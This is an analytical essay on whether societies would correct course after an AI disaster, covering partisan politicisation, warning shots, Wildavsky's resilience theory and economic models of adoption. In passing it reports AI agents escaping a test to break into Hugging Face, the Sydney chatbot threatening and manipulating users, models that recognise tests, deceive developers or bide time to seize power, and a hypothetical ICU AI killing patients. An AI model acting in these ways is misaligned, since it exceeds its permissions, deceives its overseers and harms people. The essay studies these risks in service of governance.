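# Would Society Correct Course After an AI Catastrophe, and Does Partisan Politics Change the Answer?

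## The two views and the four conditions for correction

Societies often adopt a new technology before they understand its dangers, then change how they use it after it harms people. Cars, aircraft and electric power became much safer while they were in wide use. People who work on AI governance, the laws, institutions and industry practices that steer artificial intelligence, disagree about whether AI will follow the same course. The disagreement matters most for serious disasters. If people would learn from an AI disaster and adopt better rules and habits, the next one would at least be less likely, but if they would not, the disaster may be the first of several.

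According to the correction view, societies push technologies too far, suffer for it and then put things right, and they will do the same with AI. Proponents of the politicisation view accept this history but doubt that it applies to AI. AI risk is becoming a partisan issue, especially in the United States, and the parties' supporters may interpret the same disaster differently.

### Terms

Overshoot means adopting a technology faster or more carelessly than society would choose with hindsight. In the 1880s, companies strung electric and telegraph wires over New York's streets. In 1889 a telegraph lineman, John Feeks, died in public view on a line that should have carried only a low voltage, and angry New Yorkers demanded that the companies bury the wires. They were asking for a collective correction, which is a lasting change in laws, industry practice or public behaviour, made after harm,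 that reduces the risk of the harm recurring. An outcry alone does not qualify, nor does a law that misses the cause or a good law that lapses.

Over-correction is a response that does more harm than it prevents. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns against it on principle. It counts hundreds of federal proposals a year for new rules, each against a particular technological threat, and argues that the law must not chase technology, however fast it moves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described an extreme case, in which worry about AI goes so far that nobody ever builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). In an interview that *Bostrom Goes Unheard* discusses, he called this unlikely but possible and thought it would be a tragedy.

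An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI with deaths or damage on the scale of a major disaster, whether or not society can respond afterwards. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event that society survives and that is evidence of a larger danger to come. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws public and political attention to a problem. A focusing event can also be a warning shot, but it doesn't have to be evidence of a larger danger, and a warning shot can go unnoticed.

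Politicisation happens when a question becomes tied to party identity, so that people take their position from their party. It differs from salience, which is how much attention a question gets. Suppose 20 percent of each party's supporters worry about AI, and after a year of bad news 60 percent of each do. Salience has very likely risen, but the partisan gap (the difference in percentage points between the shares of each party's supporters who give the same answer) is still zero. Now suppose 40 percent of each party's supporters worry at first, and later 60 percent of one party's and 20 percent of the other's do. If the parties are the same size, the country as a whole is as worried as before, but the partisan gap has grown from zero to 40 points.

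People can disagree bitterly about AI without the issue being politicised, if each party contains the same mix of opinions. A gap between the parties doesn't prove politicisation either, since their supporters may differ in age, work or trust in business and disagree for those reasons. The telling sign of politicisation is that people change their views when they receive a party cue, meaning information about where a party or its leaders stand.

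### The case for expecting correction

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on AI and economics, set out the correction view early and in full in late 2023, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. He criticized what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity, the habit of writing AI disaster stories in which hardly anyone reacts. In one such story, somebody uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the news fades as quickly as news of an oil spill. Barnett agreed with Stefan Schubert, who had replied that the comparison fails. People understand oil spills and do not take one as a sign of worse to come. Deaths caused by a new, poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would make them afraid of the next version.

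Barnett argued on general grounds that people think ahead, often listen to experts and naturally care about not dying. He also expected AI capabilities to rise visibly over years, leaving time to study failures in weaker systems. He pointed to the executive order, a British summit on AI safety, a congressional hearing and open letters from scientists, all of which came while AI was still fairly harmless. He estimated a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

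The evidence did not fully support the argument. Some readers objected that campaigners had worked hard for these measures, so the measures showed what effort can achieve but little about what society does unprompted. Others answered that China and the European Union had begun to regulate AI without much prompting from people who feared extinction. An executive order is also a fragile correction because a later president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did with this one on the day he took office in January 2025.

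Barnett later revised this view. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short notes begun in 2020 (Barnett, 2020), he wrote that he expects the default response to AI to be strong and probably too strong. He argued that societies tend to overregulate technologies, and he found it difficult to name one that is clearly underregulated today. In his view, more campaigning would push an already strict response further past the best level. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the thread that synthetic biology and research that makes pathogens more dangerous are underregulated. He said that AI is also badly underregulated, if only because a foreign power might steal it. Barnett gave no count of cases to support his disputed claim that societies tend to overregulate.

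*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is a reply to the claim that humanity gets only one try at controlling an AI far more intelligent than people. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu expect a long middle stage in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world. They argue that during this stage people can "observe problems, iterate, and course-correct", as engineers did with cars and planes. In 2023 Barnett expected correction to come mainly from governments, but the main example in the later essay is a developer, OpenAI, which released language models, saw what went wrong and patched later versions. Party politics has much less influence over that process. But the example concerns models that became more controllable and better at following users' instructions, which a company has strong commercial reasons to want. It does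 not show what a company would do when the harm falls on strangers.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes the democratic half of the argument in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He observes that fear or dislike of AI is a rare issue that unites voters of both parties, so if AI brings economic pain to most of them, the government will have to find an answer. He expects a much better answer if people work it out beforehand than if it comes as a backlash. In the terms above, he is describing high salience without a partisan gap. He says that his claim concerns economic harm and assumes that democracy survives.

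### The case for doubt

People can hold the politicisation view without thinking that the public is inattentive. One proponent, writing in early 2026, had initially held the correction view, assuming that some warning shot would prompt politicians to legislate in time because people had always managed it before. That confidence was based on the example of Sputnik. Americans in 1957 already had some idea of Soviet progress with bombs and missiles, but the satellite made them grasp what it meant almost all at once, and within a year Congress had put large sums into education.

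The writer doubts that a shock could still unite a country, because people now follow the news through separate feeds. A warning can reach each audience already reframed or dismissed, or get lost in noise. The essay also raises two difficulties unrelated to party. Leaps in capability now follow each other so quickly that casual observers cannot tell large ones from small ones, and people fear so many different things from AI that no single event is relevant to all of those fears. The writer also acknowledges that Sputnik, the essay's own example, is an imperfect one because it led to a race rather than restraint. Even a warning that everybody hears may lead a country to respond in the wrong way.

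The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones distinguish quiet periods, when a few agencies, committees and interest groups settle an issue in technical terms and change policy in small steps, from periods of open partisan conflict, when policy can change abruptly. American gun control moved from the first to the second after 1977, when the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. One writer, who claimed no expertise in politicisation, applied this distinction to AI safety and concluded that if one party came to oppose safety measures completely, there would be little long-term hope of averting the dangers. Neither major party had a clear stance at the time.

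Dramatic events can push an issue out of the quiet state, so a disaster could cause the politicisation that blocks the response to it. This possibility is more troubling for the correction view than any current poll, because agreement measured before a disaster may not last through one. The same author also gives reason for hope. Protecting the ozone layer largely escaped party conflict, partly because the evidence was clear and immediate and industry cooperated on the remedy. Even on guns, supporters of both parties widely agree on some measures, such as keeping weapons from people under domestic-violence restraining orders.

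Party probably influences belief through trust. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* bases its advice on persuasion largely on being someone the audience likes and trusts. Few voters will inspect an AI system's logs after a disaster. Most will rely on people who say they have, and if voters decide whom to trust by party, party will also determine which explanation they accept.

### Four conditions

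A disaster leads to a collective correction only if four things happen:

1. Survival: the disaster leaves society able to respond.
2. Recognition: people read it as evidence about the wider danger, and not merely as one accident.
3. Remedy: they act, and the action reduces that danger.
4. Durability: the action lasts.

Write S, R, M and D for the four. The chance of correction after a disaster is then

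P(correction) = P(S) × P(R | S) × P(M | S, R) × P(D | S, R, M),

where each factor is the chance of one step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. Because the factors multiply, four steps that each look likely can make a doubtful whole. The formula leaves out lucky accidents, such as a legislature that passes the right rule for the wrong reason. The factors also pull against each other, since a larger disaster is harder to explain away and harder to survive.

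In a hypothetical case, a regional grid operator in an American state lets an AI system decide which power stations to run and which lines to disconnect. During a January cold spell, the system misreads a fault and cuts power to half the region, and several hundred people die.

The survival condition fails if the blackout destroys large transformers that take a year or more to replace, and water, hospitals, banks and telephones stop working. The state then has nobody to spare for an inquiry and little ability to enforce a new rule. Politics can hardly change this after the blackout starts, but it could have done so earlier, when legislators decided whether to pay for spare transformers.

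Recognition is much more exposed to partisanship. One party's leaders blame the software company for the blackout, the other's blame the closure of coal plants, and within a week most voters accept their own side's explanation. Recognition can also fail without partisanship. Everyone may agree that the AI system caused the blackout but conclude that this one vendor wrote bad software, even though gas pipelines and waterworks rely on systems with the same weakness. There may also be no event to recognise. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak guesses that if AGI turns out badly, it will be through many causes together, with no single one to point to.

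Even if people see the wider danger, the legislature may deadlock, ban AI from grid control rooms but not from pipelines, or subsidise a faster national programme to keep a rival country from getting ahead. Politics shapes all of these outcomes, but ignorance can spoil even a remedy that both parties support. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 passed Congress with strong bipartisan backing, and its ban on breaking digital locks criminalised people who had infringed no copyright. Barnett used that law in 2023 to explain why he feared bad AI rules more than a lack of rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) similarly divides past bungled responses to new phenomena into failures of detection and failures of action, which correspond roughly to recognition and remedy.

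Durability fails later and less visibly. Suppose the state requires a human operator to approve every large disconnection. Four years later, a new majority repeals the rule because the old majority wrote it, or Congress passes a federal law that overrides state laws on the subject (preemption). Politics can threaten durability in this way at every election. Forgetfulness can also weaken the correction if the rule stays on the books while the budget for inspectors shrinks. Corrections inside the industry are less exposed to politics. If insurers refuse to cover a grid without manual overrides, the overrides may stay regardless of who governs.

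### Less confidence, the same average

Politicisation can hinder correction, but parties can also drive reform. A party that adopts AI safety as its own cause may pass stricter laws than a committee working with little public attention would have attempted, and two parties competing for voters who dislike AI may each propose stricter laws than the other. After gun law became partisan, some states loosened it by letting people carry guns without a permit, while others tightened it by widening background checks and letting courts take guns from people they judge dangerous.

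Someone who learns that AI risk is becoming partisan may therefore think failure more likely in some futures and vigorous action more likely in others. If the two changes cancel, their best estimate of the chance of correction stays the same, but they have less confidence in it because it now rests on a guess about which way the parties will go rather than on a long record of past technologies.

If the response to each disaster were independent of the last, a society that learned nothing from one would have a fresh chance with the next. But where party lines caused the failure, the same people will probably read the next disaster through the same lines and fail again. This dependence doesn't change the odds of correction after a single disaster, but it makes long runs of both failure and success more likely. The response to an early and fairly small incident therefore deserves close attention,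 because it is evidence about which kind of run a country has begun.

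## Arguments about learning from AI disasters

People who expect society to correct course after an AI disaster can point to safer cars and aircraft, but these examples don't explain why harm should lead to safety. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky offered an explanation in the 1980s. People now disagree over whether his reasoning holds for AI disasters, where an error could be enormous or come too fast for anyone to learn from it.

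### Trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky compared two strategies for dealing with danger. Under anticipation, a central authority tries to predict harm and prevent it by restricting risky trials. Under resilience, many people try things independently, some trials go wrong, and society learns to recover and do better. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, but he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

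His main reason was that anticipation demands so much knowledge. In *Risk and Safety*, he and Adam Wildavsky listed what a regulator would have to know: what the harm will be, how likely it is, and which remedy will prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires far less foresight, but it does require a large stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, that people can use on a problem nobody predicted. Economic growth therefore counts as a safety measure. The article cites an estimate that a 15 percent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is roughly right, a rule that prevents accidents can also cause deaths by slowing growth.

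According to Short's review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky did prefer anticipation where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. Where they lack either kind of knowledge, he expected prevention to do more harm than good. By that test, AI looks like a strong case for resilience, since experts disagree about both what it will do and what would make it safe.

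He also explained how failures can make a society safer, through what he called the rule of sacrifice. The stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks, and some parts will fail. If one hospital lets an AI system set drug doses and patients die, other hospitals can learn from it. But the damage has to stay within the part that failed. Short similarly stressed that backups protect a system only if they do not fail together with what they back up. A thousand hospitals that use the same AI model do not meet this condition, because one flaw could harm patients in all of them in the same week.

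Short accepted much of the theory but thought Wildavsky gave trial and error too much credit. People discover many hazards only because scientists and public agencies look for them. That monitoring has done much to improve health, and it requires a more active government than Wildavsky wanted. Short also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society but said little about how they were distributed. People harmed by someone else's experiment are unlikely to accept that it made the average person safer, and their anger may shape the rules that follow.

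### Resilience applied to AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the idea to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform society, but over decades and under human control. They argue that nobody can reliably establish an AI system's risks before people use it, so rules based on prediction suit AI poorly and lawsuits after a harm occurs work better. However, it is often unclear what caused a harm, and the threat of being sued can discourage useful work.

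Their version of resilience includes a good deal of preparation. They want governments to protect institutions such as the free press, hire technical experts, fund research on risks, set up early warning systems, require companies to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They expect these policies to be useful whatever AI turns out to be. They also favour spreading AI widely, through competition and openly released models, and having several regulators instead of one. They admit this could make it harder to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

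Narayanan and Kapoor expect most errors to stay small because organisations extend trust in stages. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of something important. The history of self-driving cars partly supports this. Cruise, which deployed its cars aggressively and had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Regulators also added curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers, after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

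In all these examples, the harm was visible and investigators could trace it to a product or a practice, which makes learning easy. All of them were also survivable. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company could become so large that its failure would bring down civilisation, and they treat that as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power.

### Errors that nobody survives

Nick Bostrom had answered arguments of this kind in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which he defined as events that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that people cannot wait for such an event, limit the damage and do better next time, because trial and error works only if someone is left to learn from the error. They have to foresee the danger and make the sacrifices needed to prevent it, and they cannot rely on institutions and policies developed from experience with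 other kinds of risk.

Wildavsky had already accepted something close to this. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that a society that sees itself as so precarious that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover".

The hard case is a danger that people could not survive and do not understand. Bostrom gives a reason to anticipate it, Wildavsky gives a reason to expect that people will anticipate it badly, and they can both be right. A compromise is to learn about the danger from small errors that people can survive, but this fails if those errors reveal little about the larger danger.

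The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, made a version of Bostrom's objection in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group expects that within two to ten years AI systems will start improving themselves in a loop that ends far above human ability. It also argues that the boldest users, not the most careful institutions, determine how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals, where a tool for predicting sepsis failed badly and modern methods are rare. In response, the group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without institutional approval. It also cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took Grok down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

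These examples weaken the claim that caution will slow adoption, but they don't show that any single failure would be unsurvivable. Whether one would be depends on the forecast of self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk because nobody knows whether its true probability is zero. The AI Futures Project responds with an analogy to COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps, one that extrapolated the growth in cases and one that trusted the general rule that very bad scenarios seldom happen. People who waited for proof that the virus would spread worldwide acted too late. The group concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. It argues only that people shouldn't treat great uncertainty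 about a danger as evidence of safety.

The two sides also disagree about what makes a society able to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI spread widely so that no single failure disables everything. Their critics doubt that a government could then act quickly after a shock. They compare the problem to tightening sanctions on terrorist groups, which would be easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Spreading the technology can help a society survive a failure while making the remedy harder to enforce. The two sides agree on many near-term measures, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the AI Futures Project describes its opponents as perhaps 75 percent allies.

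### Warnings from weaker systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss whether small errors reveal anything about large ones in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence that wanted to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and people may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

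They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might say that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that they must quickly build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the AI into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. In either case, people would recognise a danger from AI and respond by speeding up its development.

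Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI developers know enough to learn from their failures. When fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They concluded that damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line had probably started the fire, and that pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made it worse. Six of NASA's seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. By contrast, a company whose AI misbehaves retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. The comparison fairly describes how little anyone understands these models, but engineers can sometimes make a product safer without a full explanation, by testing it and limiting what it can do. This approach works much less well against an AI that behaves well because it recognises the test.

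Others have given reasons to expect more warning than this. Developers replace their models often, so a model that expects its successor to have different aims might make an early and incompetent bid for power. Models are also brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, so one might overestimate its abilities. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu expect a long period when AI systems can resist control but cannot take over. Still, a warning isn't guaranteed, because a patient model that thought it could shape its successors might prefer to wait.

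Events since then have strengthened the case for early warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that people had reacted little to earlier signs, partly because AI systems had tried to escape only occasionally and in contrived laboratory tests. In July 2026, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to work separately on tests of hacking skill. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The target was real, the failure was obvious, and people survived it. The other half of the objection still applies, since a company can treat the break-in as a problem of poorly secured test environments and fix only those.

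### What counts as a warning

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), the essayist Gwern Branwen writes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, the personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023, when it threatened users and tried to manipulate them. Some people took this as evidence of what a more capable system might do, but Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for the chatbot, treated it as a bug to patch. Sydney soon became a joke, and people made songs about it.

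Many people say that they will take AI risk seriously once there has been a warning shot. Gwern replies that this commits them to nothing if they count an event as a warning only when it persuades them. A weak system's attempt at deception will look inept, and inept threats are funny, like a small child's threat to kill you. It is safe to laugh at children because they nearly always grow into normal adults, but nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about AI.

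Gwern compares this with the Cold War, when commanders several times came close to ordering nuclear strikes. Some people who hear those stories think the world was lucky, while others conclude that the danger was exaggerated, since no war followed. Psychologists have studied the second reaction in experiments on near misses. Industrial accidents often follow from the same habit of mind, known as the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from safe practice, nothing happens, and the departure becomes routine. Investigators later find a long series of warnings that everyone had stopped noticing.

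The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania broke down on 28 March 1979. Four days later, in a letter titled *Trial Without Error* (1979), Wildavsky asked whether the accident refuted his thesis that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. He thought it didn't, because accidents only confirm that risk is part of life. Opponents of nuclear power could read the same accident as proof that they had been right.

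Gwern's argument is strongest for near misses, which is what he means by a warning shot. Several hundred deaths are harder to joke about, although people can still argue about the cause. Evidence needs interpretation, but it can still persuade people. They can avoid interpreting every event to fit their existing views by stating precisely, beforehand, which events would change their minds and what they would do in response. One campaigner for a pause in AI development recalls that safety researchers once agreed to call for a halt if a model deceived its developers about its aims. When an experiment at the AI company Anthropic produced behaviour of this kind, experts argued over whether it was what they had meant. The campaigner may exaggerate the earlier agreement, but its vagueness made it easy to avoid acting on.

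### Who has prepared the response

The same campaigner criticizes the hope that a disaster will win the argument for people who worry about AI. In one hypothetical case, an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment decides that its patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. Reports come from one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest, and some of those who accept the findings start a debate about end-of-life care.

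The campaigner argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly, and see something they can do about it. Advocates therefore have to persuade people beforehand, just as they would if no disaster were coming. COVID-19 gives this some support. Before the pandemic, specialists had warned about laboratory leaks and about research that makes viruses more dangerous. A laboratory leak remained a possible cause of the pandemic, yet Yudkowsky and Soares report that such research was still largely unchecked around the world in August 2025. They think the subject may have become harder to deal with because it is now more political.

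This objection can be overstated. Governments are usually better at reacting to problems than at foreseeing them, and it is much easier to persuade a legislature to respond to a failure that has happened than to a hypothetical one. Another writer on AI safety makes this point and concludes that advocates should prepare specifically for warning shots by making predictions and deciding in advance how to respond. On this account, a disaster can lead to political action that patient persuasion cannot achieve, provided that somebody has a good proposal ready.

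Somebody may also have a bad remedy ready when an AI disaster happens. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They mention this as a reason for hope, since politicians might use a modest AI disaster to ban superintelligence. But it also shows that a government can respond to a disaster with a policy that barely addresses its cause. Party politics matters well before any disaster. If each party has spent years preparing its own explanation and bill, the party in power may prevail whether or not its explanation is correct.

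### Sudden disasters and slow harm

Researchers who favour halting work on the most advanced AI have proposed tests for whether an event would make a good warning. The event must be plausible, sudden, early enough for people to act on it, and visceral, so that people feel its effects. People should also be surprised by it, blame AI for it, and turn against further AI development instead of favouring more.

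An attack on essential services can do well on the first four. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, and the company stopped pumping. Drivers queued to panic-buy petrol and the White House became involved, although the attackers had damaged no equipment. In 2015, a technically more serious attack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but drew little attention abroad outside the security profession. Disruption to daily life seems to have mattered more than technical severity, though Americans may also have paid more attention to their own country.

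A pandemic would be at least as visceral, but people might never prove that AI had helped cause it. Scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza came from, and a virus designed with an AI model might carry no sign that AI was involved. A severe outbreak could also occupy governments for years while companies continued to develop AI.

Slow harm is plausible almost by definition, and it often leaves time to act, but there may be no moment when people notice it. For example, police forces have used drones to drop tear gas, and drones and ground robots are now used in combat in Ukraine. Each step toward armed robots has been small enough to get used to, and none has caused worldwide alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem with social media. When a car crashes, it is fairly easy to tell whether the product failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers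 at once. The harm that people attribute to algorithmic feeds is spread over years and has many possible causes, the research is still in dispute, and regulators have been slow.

Gradual harm is harder to recognise than a sudden disaster, but it leaves a society better able to find a remedy and to revise it if it fails. Courts, newspapers and elections keep working, researchers have time to measure the harm, and voters who ignore the problem at one election may care about it at the next. Barak's expectation that economic pain from AI would force governments to act depends on harm of this kind.

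The tests are also stricter than necessary for judging whether society would correct course. Under them, a warning succeeds only if it leads to effective limits on the development of superintelligence. If a country responded to an AI-made virus with better vaccines and stricter checks on laboratories that make DNA, that response would count as a diversion. Yet if those measures lasted and made another such pandemic less likely, they would be a partial collective correction, even though they would not address other dangers from AI.

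### Less time to learn

All of these arguments assume that people will have time between disasters to investigate, argue and legislate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give reasons to think that this time could shrink in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

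Better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which produces still better systems. Discoveries also tend to get harder as the easy ones run out, which works against this feedback loop. Economists summarise the balance in a number, r, the returns to research effort. Once research is fully automated, progress slows if r is below 1, continues at a steady rate if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. One analysis of past progress in three areas of AI research gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

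Suppose a legislature needs two years to investigate a disaster and pass a law. At today's pace of AI progress, the law takes effect when AI systems are two years more advanced than the one that failed. At ten times that pace, they are ahead by what would now take twenty years, and the law may regulate a kind of system that nobody still uses. Several more disasters could happen in the meantime, and each could come from a system unlike the last.

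Defences might speed up as well. Chan and colleagues note that in computer security, AI could accelerate both attacks and protection, so that the two keep pace. In biology, AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer the vaccine. Faster AI would likewise speed up a company's corrections to its own software more than corrections that need hearings, votes and inspectors. Developers would then do much of the learning, and they have the strongest interest in a narrow explanation of what went wrong.

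Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast is far from certain. The estimates of r come from limited data and simplified models. If experiments need ever more computing power as AI systems grow, better software alone may not produce an explosion. Even very capable AI would have to wait for laboratory experiments, supply chains and permits. It might also outperform people in a few fields long before it did so in most. Either delay would give society more time. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that new methods affect the world only when people adopt them. If adoption is as slow as they expect, a legislature could still learn from an accident in the usual way.

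Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare plans in advance and carry them out as evidence of benefits and risks appears. They suggest emergency plans for a loss of control, options for pausing particular research at data centres, and compulsory reports on how much AI research is now done by AI systems. Most versions of the correction view rely on a disaster to create the political will for such measures. If progress becomes very fast, legislators would have to pass them without a disaster to prompt them, and the next majority would have to leave them in place until they were needed.

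## Formal models of learning, growth and racing

Economists who model trial and error have to specify how fast people learn about a danger, how much damage they can undo, and who decides, all of which a verbal argument can leave vague. Their models of AI reach conflicting conclusions, mostly because they start from different assumptions, and the equations make it fairly easy to find which assumption is responsible.

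### Waiting to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster comes at an unpredictable time, and from then on every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some sectors can then switch back, but others can't. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harm learning.

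Write m for the chance that the technology is dangerous and λ for the yearly rate at which a real danger shows itself. A year without a disaster is mild good news, so m falls over time:

change in m per year = −λ × m × (1 − m)

Write k for the chance that a sector cannot switch back. The sector should adopt the new technology once

yearly gain > m × λ × k × lifetime loss

where the lifetime loss is the present value of everything the sector would lose by being stuck with the technology after a disaster.

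In the numerical example, m starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent, half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 quiet years, m has fallen to about 8 percent, and the new technology yields about 13 percent more output than the old one if it improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster. In a sector where the damage would equal output, the right-hand side is about 11 percent of output, less than the 13 percent gain, so the sector should switch. Where the damage would be five times output, the right-hand side is about 78 percent, so the sector should wait. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

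Waiting is worthwhile because m falls in the meantime and because a mistake may be permanent. Learning alone would not justify the delay. If every sector could switch back, k and the right-hand side would both be zero, and each sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

It can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. When the new technology improves 1.8 points a year faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. This is because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities, while a short delay sacrifices little relative to the very large benefits still to come. The result reverses if the damage is small relative to output.

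Companies bear only part of the damage, so they put a smaller loss into the same condition and adopt too early, which is a precise form of overshoot. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax equal to the expected damage that a company ignores, or a ban on the technology in the most dangerous sectors until enough years have passed without a disaster. In their model, only irreversibility prevents correction after a disaster, because everyone recognises what has happened and every sector that can switch back does so at once.

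Acemoglu and Lensman's weakest assumption is that λ stays the same however many sectors use the technology, which means society learns as much from a technology that no sector uses as from one that every sector uses. They defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, and they suggest that later work should relax it.

### Learning through use

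*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2024), does relax this assumption. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so there is no learning without adoption.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if harmful, damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Without any prospect of learning, a government should adopt AI only if it puts the chance of harm below 25 percent. If it can reverse adoption, though, it should adopt AI everywhere and drop it if the harm appears. The expected value of this policy is

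1 − 4m + 0.9 × (1 − m)

which stays positive until m reaches about 39 percent. Even a fairly pessimistic government should go ahead, because it is paying for information.

When adoption is permanent, optimists should adopt AI more slowly and pessimists may adopt it faster. With the same numbers, a government that put the chance of harm at exactly 25 percent should adopt AI in half the economy and wait for the results. Gans also considers the case in which laboratories do the learning without any adoption. In that case he agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that if adoption is permanent, learning is at most a reason to delay.

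So the policy depends on where people learn about AI's harms. Laboratory tests work well when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as they roughly do for medicines and building materials. They work less well for a social media algorithm, whose effects depend on how millions of people respond to it. With AI agents, a test can itself cause harm outside the laboratory, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test.

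Gans adds that a regulator needs an alternative design to switch to. By the time a harm appears, the dominant design may be so far ahead that no alternative is practical. He cites nuclear power, where military needs took priority over safety and efficiency in the choice of reactor. He recommends public funding for AI designs that the market neglects.

A weakness of his case for fast adoption is that it assumes there is always a second period. If the harm could destroy society, full adoption would be a very dangerous way to learn about it. His case also assumes that full adoption reveals any harm within one period, which rules out slow harms.

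### Growing rich enough to be careful

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a society that becomes safer by growing richer, without learning anything about the danger. While poor, it accepts risky technologies because it badly needs what they produce. As it grows richer, it gains less from further consumption and has more to lose, so it gives up more to stay alive. Risk can therefore follow a Kuznets curve, rising and then falling, as pollution often does when a country develops.

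Write A for the level of technology, which grows at a steady rate, and x for the share of its potential output that society actually consumes. Society gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous production methods, for instance, or by paying for pandemic detection. The yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation is

risk = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant, α and β are positive, and β is greater than both α and 1. If x stays the same, risk rises as technology advances. If society cuts x, risk falls.

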